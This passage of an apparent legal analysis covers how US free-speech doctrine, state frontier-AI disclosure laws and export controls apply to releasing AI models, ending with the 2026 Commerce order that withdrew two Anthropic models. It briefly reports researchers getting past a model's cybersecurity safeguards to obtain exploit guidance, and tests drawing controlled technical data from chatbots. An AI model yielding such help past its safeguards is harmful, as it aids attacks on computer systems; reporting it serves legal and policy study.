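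| Clause | Redraft | Rule it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Exempt papers, source code, and weights sent to named researchers who keep them secure | A neutral rule must not burden much more speech than needed |
| 2. Grounds | Refuse only if published tests show that the model can (a) break into defended computer networks unaided, or (b) give a novice working instructions for a listed pathogen that public sources and existing models do not give | *Lakewood* |
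| 3. Conditions | Only blocks on the tested ability, or access for vetted users; the agency must try these before refusing | Least restrictive means |
| 4. Proof | The agency must prove that a ground applies | *Freedman* |
| 5. Time | The agency grants the licence or goes to court within 28 days; silence counts as approval | *Freedman* |
| 6. Court | A judge rules within 30 days, hearing secret evidence in private | *Freedman* |
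| 7. Duration | The licence does not expire, and only a court can revoke it | *Lakewood* |

The 28-day period comes from Chicago's park permit rules, which did not require officials to judge content, so a court might not accept it here. Testing a model also takes longer than watching a film, so the act could let developers submit an early version, as Brennan suggested for films. Some developers already voluntarily let government testers try their models. The judge in clause 6 would also have a hard job. In the hydrogen bomb case, Warren considered appointing a panel of experts but decided that it would only give him more conflicting opinions.

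Ground (a) would probably survive. A court that followed *Corley* would treat it as content-neutral, and the agency might not have to use all of the stricter procedure.

Ground (b) is much less certain to survive a challenge. It is content-based, though narrow enough that it might pass strict scrutiny. A court that insisted on Stewart's test would require proof that releasing this model would surely and immediately cause a catastrophe, and no evaluation score could prove that. A careful drafter would put the grounds in separate sections, so that (a) could stay in force if a court struck down (b).

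Requiring permission in advance is also easier to justify for weights than for hosted access. An agency could still get a hosted model shut off after release, so a challenger could argue that a licence is not the least restrictive means. The government would answer that a user needs to obtain the instructions only once.

Under the redraft, the tests could fall behind the technology because, as Mark and Scher warn, agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments. They note an exemption for rules on military or foreign affairs. An agency that could rewrite its tests very quickly would keep up, but it would also regain much of the discretion the redraft took away.

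### Disclosure instead of permission

The three American states with the most prominent laws on frontier models (the most capable AI models) have mainly required companies to disclose information. Unlike a licensing law, a disclosure law lets a developer publish certain facts and release its model without waiting for an official's approval.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The report includes the model's release date, its forms of output and any restrictions on its use, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. They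 must review the framework every year and publish any materially changed version, with their reasons, within 30 days. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law protects certain whistleblowers.

This part of the law gives no one the power to block a release, because a developer could publish its report and its model at the same time, and no official has to read the report first. However, California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. If the framework promised never to release a certain kind of model, the developer would have to amend it before releasing one or risk the fine.

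The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 went further. It prohibited large developers from deploying a model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", as A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports. The law firm noted that nobody yet knew what counted as unreasonable. This was a prohibition rather than a licensing scheme, because each developer would have judged the risk for itself and faced the consequences later. A court order under the Act to stop a particular release would have been much closer to the injunctions against the newspapers.

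The legislature then repealed and replaced that text under a deal with the governor. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new version largely copies California's law. The official text from the New York State Senate and the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) give the same statement of purpose, that the law should "create more transparency" while safety depends partly on developers taking due care. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* lists a published framework and at least annual review among the duties.

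The additions New York kept require large developers to file disclosure statements with the state every two years and pay fees, and they let officials make further rules, according to MultiState. The amended act does not appear to let anyone approve or refuse a model. If officials used their rulemaking power to allow deployment only when they found a developer's statement satisfactory, the filing requirement would become a licence, and they would need the standards a licence requires.

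Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to another Morrison Foerster alert, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Because the audits are annual rather than tied to each release, the requirement does not make a developer wait for an auditor's approval before releasing a model.

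#### Compelled speech

Disclosure laws raise their own First Amendment problem because they compel companies to speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests courts might apply. Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. Courts apply a version of intermediate scrutiny to commercial speech, such as advertising. The most lenient test, named after the *Zauderer* case, covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures about a product, and most laws reviewed under it pass.

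xAI has challenged a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend it. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help customers compare models. But he declined to apply the lenient test, which the Supreme Court has used only for misleading advertising, and he warned that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of eventually winning. The company's appeal was before the Ninth Circuit in June.

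SB 53 may be more vulnerable than the training-data law because an assessment of catastrophic risk is a judgment on a disputed subject, whereas a list of data sources is factual. The Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children, reasoning that it forced businesses to give opinions. It upheld a notice about mobile phone radiation in 2019. But later panels rejected cancer warnings about two chemicals because scientists disagreed about the danger, and experts disagree at least as much about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

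The duty to publish a framework is probably legally safer than the duty to assess risk. When the Ninth Circuit blocked a reporting law for social media companies in 2024, it suggested that a state could still require them to disclose existing policies. Sokhansanj and Arnold similarly advise legislators to ask companies for facts rather than judgments. A state that followed this advice could require a developer to publish its tests and their results, and let readers decide how dangerous the model is.

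## How do arms and export rules treat technical information?

The United States required licences for sending some technical information abroad decades before anyone trained a large language model. Two sets of federal rules impose these requirements. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other military items on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items with both civilian and military uses and many ordinary goods. Karn, Bernstein and Junger all challenged export rules like these when they sued over encryption code.

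Both sets of rules require permission in advance and apply to information as well as objects, so they resemble the licensing schemes that courts distrust. They avoid most conflicts with the First Amendment by exempting public information. But the exemptions differ, so someone who wants to post a file online may need approval under one set of rules but not the other.

### What the rules cover

The ITAR controls "technical data", which 22 CFR § 120.33 defines as information required to design, make, operate, repair or modify a defence article, such as blueprints, photographs and instructions. The definition also covers software directly related to a defence article, but not general scientific and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities. The nearest equivalent in the EAR is "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

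Technical information can be exported without leaving the United States. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the country counts as a "deemed export". The rule treats the release as if it went to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. The bureau's *§ 734.15 Release* counts conversations and inspections that reveal the technology as releases. An engineer in Ohio who explains a controlled process to a colleague from Brazil may therefore need the same licence as one who emails it to São Paulo. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), now at § 120.50, also treat such disclosures as exports.

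The deemed-export rule in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) does not cover object code. Model weights are about as unreadable as object code, but according to the Harvard Law Review essay, giving a foreign person access to weights is probably a release of technology, which the rule does cover.

The exemptions for public information appear in the Code of Federal Regulations at § 120.34 for the ITAR and § 734.7 for the EAR.

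| | ITAR | EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the exemption | Public domain | Published |
| Books, newspapers and libraries | Exempt | Exempt |
| Open conferences | Exempt if held in the United States | Exempt anywhere |
| Posting on a public website | Not listed, except as a release that the responsible agency has approved | Exempt, if readers may pass the information on |
| Fundamental research | Exempt at accredited US universities, if scientists ordinarily publish such results | Exempt for any researcher who intends to publish |

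The EAR also exempt most printed matter, including sheet music and children's painting books.

Fundamental research under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) is research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and that the researchers have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or national security reasons. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's § 734.8 on fundamental research, results become subject to the EAR if a company decides to keep them proprietary. An AI company might therefore need a licence to share a new training method with a foreign colleague if it keeps it secret, but not if it publishes the method.

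### How the government's lawyers saw the problem

In 1978 President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, asked the Justice Department whether the ITAR could lawfully restrict research on cryptography. The department's lawyers replied that the rules were presumptively unconstitutional. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981) later summarised that opinion as saying that the rules could make an "exporter" of nearly anyone who discussed technical data where a foreigner might hear. The lawyers thought the State Department could fix the scheme for cryptography if it adopted precise standards and took responsibility for getting prompt court review whenever it refused a licence. The Supreme Court had required much the same safeguards of Maryland's film censors in *Freedman*.

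At about the same time, a criminal case, *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), reached the Ninth Circuit. Edler Industries, an American aerospace firm, had agreed to help a French company with a tape-wrapping technique. The State Department refused to license the export, but Edler sent the information anyway. According to the appeals court's opinion, the firm was fined $25,000, and Vernon Edler received a two-year sentence, suspended on condition that he spend ten weekends in a jail-type institution.

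Edler argued that the government could not require a licence for speech. The Ninth Circuit avoided striking down the rules by holding that they covered only data significantly and directly related to specific items on the Munitions List. If the data also had peaceful uses, the rules applied only if the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient intended the prohibited use. The court said that, on this reading, the rules controlled the conduct of helping foreign firms obtain military equipment and did not interfere with protected speech. It ordered a new trial.

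In December 1980 the State Department proposed revised rules. The following July the U.S. Department of Justice sorted the cases they might reach into three groups:

- **Help under an agreement.** A firm gives technical advice to a foreign enterprise, as Edler did. The government may require a licence.
- **Sales promotion.** A firm hands out technical data to sell weapons or know-how. The government may probably require a licence, because advertising gets less protection.
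- **Sharing with no foreign connection.** A university lecturer explains something useful for making arms, knowing that a listener might take it abroad. A licence requirement is presumptively an unconstitutional prior restraint.

The memorandum allowed an exception to the last rule for a grave and immediate threat, such as giving an adversary military information for current use against the United States.

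This division still makes good sense, but the reasoning about agreements has a gap. The lawyers relied on *Giboney* to compare Edler to someone who gives a bank robber information as part of a conspiracy. But robbery is a crime, while the French company broke no American law by making equipment in France. The lawyers acknowledged this and answered that the government still had a compelling interest in stopping Americans from helping. That interest may justify a restriction, but it doesn't show that the advice falls outside the First Amendment.

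In a footnote to the memorandum, the lawyers also questioned whether the foreign firm's present intentions should matter so much. They observed that once a firm acquires a dangerous technical capacity abroad, its intentions may change and the United States may have no way to respond. The same argument applies strongly to model weights, since whoever obtains them can use them for a different purpose every day. Accepting the argument would also remove much of the protection that *Edler* gave to information with peaceful uses.

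A separate Justice Department opinion on the dual-use rules concluded, according to a summary by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that a licensing system would probably be constitutional only if it were limited to exports likely to cause the kind of grave harm required in the Pentagon Papers case. A law that punished people after they exported something could cover much more.

These opinions do not bind courts, but they influenced the State Department. In 1980 it told the public that nobody needed approval to publish data within the United States, and in 1984 it revised the ITAR in response to First Amendment concerns.

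#### A professor's conviction

*United States v. Roth* (2011) shows that researchers can still go to prison for sharing data privately. John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project that used plasma to control the flight of drones. He gave graduate students from China and Iran access to project data and took some of it on a trip to China. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

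The Sixth Circuit upheld Roth's conviction. It required prosecutors to prove that he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data were on the Munitions List. The appeal concerned the statute rather than the First Amendment, and Roth had passed data to particular people rather than publishing it, so the ruling provides little guidance on publication. University research loses the ITAR's research exemption if the government funds it under specific controls on who may see the results. A professor who shared the weights of a military model developed under a similar contract could therefore face the same charges, however courts eventually rule on posting weights publicly.

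### The federal fight over gun files

Until May 2013, the State Department had held back from restricting publication. On 5 May, Cody Wilson, the founder of Defense Distributed, posted files for the Liberator pistol. Three days later the department wrote to him that he might have released technical data without the required authorisation and should take the files down immediately. He did, but more than 100,000 people had already downloaded them. *The Right to Code and Share Arms* (Blackman, 2020) describes what followed in detail, but Blackman is one of the company's lawyers, so this is one side's account.

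The company sued in 2015, and a federal trial judge in Texas refused to let it post the files while the case continued. He applied intermediate scrutiny because he found that the ITAR regulated speech on a particular topic, but not because of its message. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the usual definition of a content-based rule, which includes rules that single out a subject.

In *Defense Distributed v. Department of State* (2016), two of three Fifth Circuit judges upheld the refusal of a preliminary injunction without deciding whether the company was likely to win on free speech. They found instead that national security outweighed what they regarded as a temporary loss to the company. Judge Warren had reasoned similarly about the hydrogen bomb article, but he did explain why he thought the evidence met the test for a prior restraint.

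Judge Jones dissented. She considered the ITAR a content-based prior restraint as applied to publishing lawful, unclassified information online, since officials had acted only because the files concerned firearms. In her view, the licensing process also gave officials almost unlimited discretion and lacked the procedural safeguards that courts require. She found the government's case inconsistent because its lawyers said people could freely circulate the same information at American conferences, trade shows and libraries, even though a foreign visitor could attend the conference or read the book.

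Jones made the stronger free speech argument, partly because the majority barely addressed the issue. The government could have replied that a website reaches far more foreigners than a library does, but that would only justify treating websites as more dangerous, not the lack of deadlines and standards. The full court voted 9–5 not to rehear the case, and the Supreme Court declined to take it in January 2018.

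#### The settlement and the states

A settlement signed on 29 June 2018 then gave Defense Distributed much of what it had failed to win in court. The State Department promised to license the files for unlimited public release and to work on removing them from the Munitions List. Blackman cites a news report in which the State Department said that Justice Department lawyers had expected to lose on First Amendment grounds. The licence arrived on 27 July, and that evening Wilson posted nine design files and one file ready for a printer.

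The files stayed up for five days. A group of states, eventually nineteen, and the District of Columbia sued in *Washington v. Department of State*, arguing that the settlement violated the Tenth Amendment and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. A federal judge in Washington State blocked the settlement. The ruling restored a restraint on publication that the State Department had agreed to lift, in a lawsuit mainly about administrative procedure.

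In January 2020 the government tried again by moving many firearms, and the related files, from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Posting the files on a public website would ordinarily have ended control over them, because the EAR treats information posted that way as published. But the department added an exception, now § 734.7(c). Files for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver, stay under control when someone posts them online in a format ready for a 3D printer or other computer-controlled machine.

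States challenged the transfer, and a judge blocked the part covering the files. According to Thompson Hine's *Transfer of 3D Printed Gun Technology and Software to the EAR* (2021), the Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 27 April 2021, ruling that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the State Department puts on the Munitions List. The new rule took effect on 26 May. International Trade Insights' *After 9th Circuit Mandate BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction over 3D Printed Firearms* (2021) explains that the Commerce Department treats posting such a file as a release to every country in the world and requires the publisher to get a licence.

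The exception is much narrower than the rule the State Department had enforced against Wilson. It does not cover a printed listing or a history of the pistol, and it probably does not cover most design files, because Blackman says a user has to convert a design file into thin layers, with the right settings, before a printer can use it. The Commerce Department limited the exception to machine-ready files and so focused on what code does, as the Second Circuit had in *Corley*. The department still requires permission before publication, so a publisher who could show that a machine-ready file is speech could use most of Jones's arguments against that requirement.

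The rules have a separate exception for encryption. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* exempts a printed book of encryption source code but controls the same code in electronic form, with some relief for publicly available code that meets further conditions. Karn challenged this distinction in a lawsuit in the 1990s, and it remains in the regulations.

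### Model weights and the publication gap

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Besides limiting exports of advanced chips, it created the first export control category for model weights. The category covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but only if the developer had not published the weights. The Commerce Department judged that the benefits of letting developers publish weights "currently outweigh the risks". The category also excluded any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, because nobody would have much reason to steal it.

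The weight controls never operated in practice. In May 2025, under President Trump, the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. A year later, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still described the rule as subject to a non-enforcement policy. In June 2026, the department used a different part of the EAR against Anthropic's models.

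If the Diffusion Rule were in force, a California company would need a licence to send the weights of a very large model privately to a foreign laboratory. It could avoid this requirement by posting the weights on a public website, where the laboratory and anyone else could download them.

The EAR's exemption for published weights harms security less than it seems to, even though it looks absurd as security policy. Companies that have spent a great deal on a model usually don't want to give it away, and the EAR still cover weights that they keep private, even if they sell hosted access. To qualify for the exemption, a company would also have to let people redistribute the weights, since § 734.7 exempts only information available without restrictions on further dissemination. A developer that posted weights for anyone who promised not to pass them on might still need a licence.

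The gap for published weights also makes the control easier to defend. A licence for a private transfer to a foreign laboratory resembles the licence that Edler lacked. To close the gap, the Commerce Department would have to write an exception for weights into § 734.7, as it did for gun files. That rule would do the most to keep weights from foreign governments, but it is also the most likely to be a prior restraint, because a developer would need permission to publish even if it had no foreign customers and meant its release for American researchers. The Justice Department found a licence requirement presumptively unconstitutional in that situation in 1981.

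This analysis assumes that model weights are speech when a developer posts them. Even if they are, the government's lawyers could cite the gun-file exception as a precedent. The precedent is weak because that exception covers machine-ready files for one kind of product, whereas an exception for weights would cover models used for a wide range of tasks.

The government could also restrict publication by adding a category of model to the Munitions List. A developer would then probably need approval to post the weights, because the ITAR do not treat an unapproved web posting as public domain. That might work for software designed to guide missiles, but it would be much harder to justify for a general-purpose model, which is not obviously "directly related" to any defence article, as *Edler* required.

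### The Berman Amendment

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act also lets the President restrict foreign transactions, and the Treasury uses it to impose sanctions. But the Berman Amendment, 50 U.S.C. § 1702(b)(3), bars the President from using the act to restrict the exchange of "informational materials", such as books, films and recordings. In 2020 two federal judges relied on the amendment when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok.

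The amendment gives a developer a way to win without a First Amendment ruling. But it does not limit the EAR, which rest on a different statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A President who wanted to stop people from sending weights abroad would therefore have good reason to use the EAR, as the Commerce Department did in 2026.

Whether the amendment covers weights is uncertain. Nobody reads weights for their content, so it is hard to call them "informational", just as it is hard to argue that they are speech because all information is speech. But the Treasury's regulations protect materials that already exist at the time of the exchange. Weights exist before a developer sends them, whereas a chatbot composes its answer only after the user asks. The amendment might therefore protect weights better than a chatbot's answers, even though anyone can read the answers and few people can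 understand the weights.

### Treating answers as exports

Even with controls on model weights, a foreign engineer could still ask an American chatbot for help with a radar. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing rules already cover the chatbot's answer. Neither the ITAR nor the EAR distinguishes information by who or what produced it. Information required to make a defence article is technical data whether it comes from an engineer or a model.

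The essay reports a test by the Law Reform Institute, which worked with a former adviser to the State Department on classifying such data. Models from four leading American developers each produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category of the Munitions List. The testers asked plain questions, without tricks to get past safeguards. They did not build anything from the answers, so the test does not show whether the answers were accurate.

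The exemptions cover the many answers that only repeat what is already public. *Just Security* gives two good reasons why other answers might not be exempt. A model can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published, and an answer sent to one user is not a publication, even if anybody could have asked the same question. Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb raised a similar problem, because he worked from unclassified sources but officials still considered the result secret.

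On this view the exporter is the company that runs the model, since it decides who gets access. Civil liability under the export rules is strict, so the company could be liable even if a user tricked the model into answering. The company would also have to know each user's nationality and location, because an answer that is lawful for a Canadian may need a licence for someone else. *Just Security* accepts that no current system can reliably make those decisions in the time it takes to answer a prompt.

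Strict liability is also the part of the proposal that conflicts most clearly with *Edler*. The Ninth Circuit held that an exporter of information with both peaceful and military uses could be convicted only if it knew or had reason to know of the prohibited use, so that the rules would not interfere with the exchange of scientific information. A company whose model explains antenna design to an anonymous student has no such knowledge. *Edler* was a criminal case, and a court might require less knowledge for a civil penalty. But a company facing large penalties for answers it cannot classify would probably refuse to discuss whole subjects with anyone, and American users would lose lawful answers that no official had reviewed. The Supreme Court objected to a similar effect when Los Angeles made booksellers liable for books they hadn't read.

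The government has a stronger case when the company knows more about its customer. If a foreign missile manufacturer bought a subscription and the company helped it adapt a model to guidance work, the arrangement would closely resemble Edler's contract with the French firm. So would continuing to serve a user after learning that the user worked for a foreign military. A licence requirement limited to such customers would restrict only the technical assistance they receive, so students could still ask about antennas.

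*Just Security* recommends partial enforcement, with agencies concentrating on the most sensitive technologies, accepting that safeguards will sometimes fail, and considering whether foreign models offer the same help. For AI companies' foreign employees, who may use internal models with fewer safeguards, it suggests the access logs and staff screening that defence contractors already use. Those measures raise fewer speech problems because an employer knows who its staff are and can limit their access without refusing answers to the public.

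## What happened when the US government ordered two deployed models withdrawn?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign national use two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic then switched both off for everyone. The US government had never before used export controls to take a commercial AI model off the market. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful or whether it was a prior restraint.

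### From release to withdrawal and back

Anthropic had released the models on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, whose filters blocked many cybersecurity requests, including a good number of harmless ones. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending computer systems.

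The US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. President Trump had also signed an executive order on 2 June that invited developers, on a voluntary basis, to show officials their most capable models for up to 30 days before release.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the government learned of their report. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the problem was and how Anthropic reacted. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours" (IAPP, *The global implications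 of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

That evening, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as narrow and the software flaws it had exposed as minor, already known and ones that other public models could also find. The company said that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It later reported that several less capable models had found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also gotten Fable 5 to show how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5.

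The company ran those tests itself. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, but S&P Global's (2026) account of the hearing mentions no findings.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not say why the restriction was necessary. The export rules count people on work visas as foreign persons, but not lawful permanent residents, so the order covered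 some of Anthropic's staff.

Anthropic cut off Americans, which Lutnick had not told it to do, because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had been evaluating the models, also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts urged Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

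He partly did so on 26 June. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable. Formally, an American organisation had needed a licence only for its foreign staff. But because Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to organisations the government had approved, officials were now in effect choosing which American organisations could use it.

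Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. He added that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

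Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases. The filter also stops a larger number of harmless requests during routine coding and passes them to an older model. By Anthropic's account, the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that judgment included the old safeguards, the department's testers thought well of the ones that had supposedly made the order necessary.

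### The legal basis

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs an export licence. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but an order covering every foreigner in the world was new.

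One of the two provisions Lutnick cited, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up in military-intelligence use. Mayer Brown thinks the department had a factual basis for that finding, given what the models could reportedly do. But the section concerns specified countries, such as China and Russia, and the order applied equally to a programmer in Canada. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that Lutnick did not say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

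There is a reasonable argument for applying the order worldwide to Fable 5. Anyone could sign up, including a foreign intelligence service using a false name from any country, and a company that cannot check who its users are cannot keep spies out. The argument is much weaker for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, and for Anthropic's employees, whose identities the company knew. Lutnick relaxed the order for those partners and employees on 26 June.

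He also cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. This provision suits a worldwide rule better because it is not tied to a list of countries. But the statute also sets out a process for identifying such technologies. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and notified the public, as they read the law to require (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, 2026).

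Kessler told Congress in July that no interagency review had taken place and that "is informed" letters do not need one. The second claim may be right for the military-intelligence provision, but it does not obviously settle the question about the statute, because putting a decision in a letter does not normally let an agency skip a step that Congress required.

There is also some doubt about what the department was controlling. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, but Lutnick did not name one. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

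The department had few better powers available. Treasury sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so sanctions law applies to hosted access more clearly than the EAR do, but the Berman Amendment limits what sanctions can restrict. Mayer Brown suggests the department could instead publish technical thresholds in the export rules' holding category for new technologies. Every developer would then know what required a licence, which would avoid some of the worst features of a secret letter to one company.

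### Is using a model the same as receiving it?

Even if the models were controlled technology, the department still had to show that Anthropic exported them. Rozenshtein thinks the law fits the model weights best, since they are the technology. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect only the company's foreign employees, some of whom might be the researchers best able to fix the problem.

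He also thinks the department could arguably treat dangerous answers as technology, because code that helps someone attack a network may be information needed to use a controlled item. That would be a reason to stop those answers, but it would justify stopping all the others only if Anthropic's filters could not separate them, and the two sides disputed whether they could. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that Lutnick restricted the models by name and did not mention particular outputs.

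Remote use by foreigners inside the United States is a deemed export only if it involves a "release" of technology. When the Bureau of Industry and Security revised its rules in 2016, it explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, hosted access to Fable 5 is far from a release.

The bureau had also written three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, on software that customers use over the internet. Mayer Brown reads them as consistently treating such use as outside the export rules, and notes they were still on the bureau's website at the end of June. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Together, the bill and the opinions make the department's reading hard to defend, although legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm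 a power an agency already has.

The department could respond by pointing to distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough answers can reproduce much of what a model does, giving access to it resembles a slow transfer of the technology. Anthropic would struggle to deny this because it has repeatedly accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' capabilities this way.

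The Harvard Law Review essay responds with a comparison to object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though engineers can, with a lot of work, reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, access should not count as a release merely because laborious extraction is possible. This argument is persuasive for a foreign student in Boston but less helpful for someone in Beijing, because the exclusion applies only to deemed exports. A company that sends a controlled program abroad still exports it, whatever form the code is in.

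A better objection is that distillation has little to do with the order. The risk of distillation was the same on the day Anthropic launched Fable 5, and a lawyer who asks for help with a contract transfers almost nothing. The government acted after it learned of a way around cybersecurity safeguards, and it relented after Anthropic built a filter against that bypass. The filter does not stop a rival from copying the model through questions about chemistry or French grammar. Distillation may help the department claim authority over hosted access, but it does not explain why the department used that authority on 12 June.

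The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might have had a defence under the EAR's exclusion for published software, because the model was so widely used. That defence seems unlikely to work, because the exclusion depends on people being free to pass the software on, and Fable 5 users never had a copy.

### The customer who sued

Anthropic complied with the order and did not challenge it in court. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech sued the government in the federal trial court in Washington. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. It built its product on Anthropic's models, and its development team included Canadians working in Canada. It described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", asked the court to set the order aside, and said it would seek a preliminary injunction in the meantime.

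Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's authority under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Its strongest argument was probably that the department had no power over remote access because remote access is not an export.

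The other two claims had clear weaknesses. Legion said Fable 5 was informational material under the Berman Amendment, but that amendment limits only the emergency powers act, which Lutnick had not cited. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on judicial review. All the claims in MLex's summary rest on statutes, so a victory for Legion might have left the First Amendment question open.

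Legion dropped the case in July, after Anthropic had restored access. Its law firm, Spencer Fane, reported the dismissal in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), where Shutzer said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

Legion might have been able to continue its case. The Supreme Court decided *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* after the order against the press had expired, because such orders tend to end before the courts can finish reviewing them. Lutnick had also expressly kept the power to reimpose the controls. But Legion was a small company whose software was working again, so it had little reason to pay for a test case.

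### Whose speech did the order restrict?

The order was plainly state action toward foreign users. A court would probably also reject any government argument that Anthropic alone chose to cut off Americans, because the company faced criminal penalties for serving even one foreigner and could not tell which users were foreign.

The Supreme Court said in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020) that foreign citizens outside US territory have no constitutional rights, so the order was easiest to defend where it applied to people abroad. Americans who lost access to the models, and foreigners living in the United States, who also have free speech rights, were best placed to bring a First Amendment claim.

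The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the digital-rights group that supported Bernstein's lawsuit in the 1990s, argued in a June 2026 statement that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns as the old controls on encryption. It reasoned that people need the best tools to speak freely and to secure their own systems, and that officials can easily abuse export controls, especially without clear and fair standards. EFF accepted that cybersecurity risks might eventually justify limited rules.

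The comparison with Bernstein and Junger is stronger on procedure than on speech. They wanted to publish their code, whereas Anthropic wanted to sell access to a model whose code and weights it kept secret. EFF also relies on the principle that "code is speech", which has helped publishers little in court. Fable 5's users would do better to argue that they used the model to produce their own writing, or that they had a right to receive its answers.

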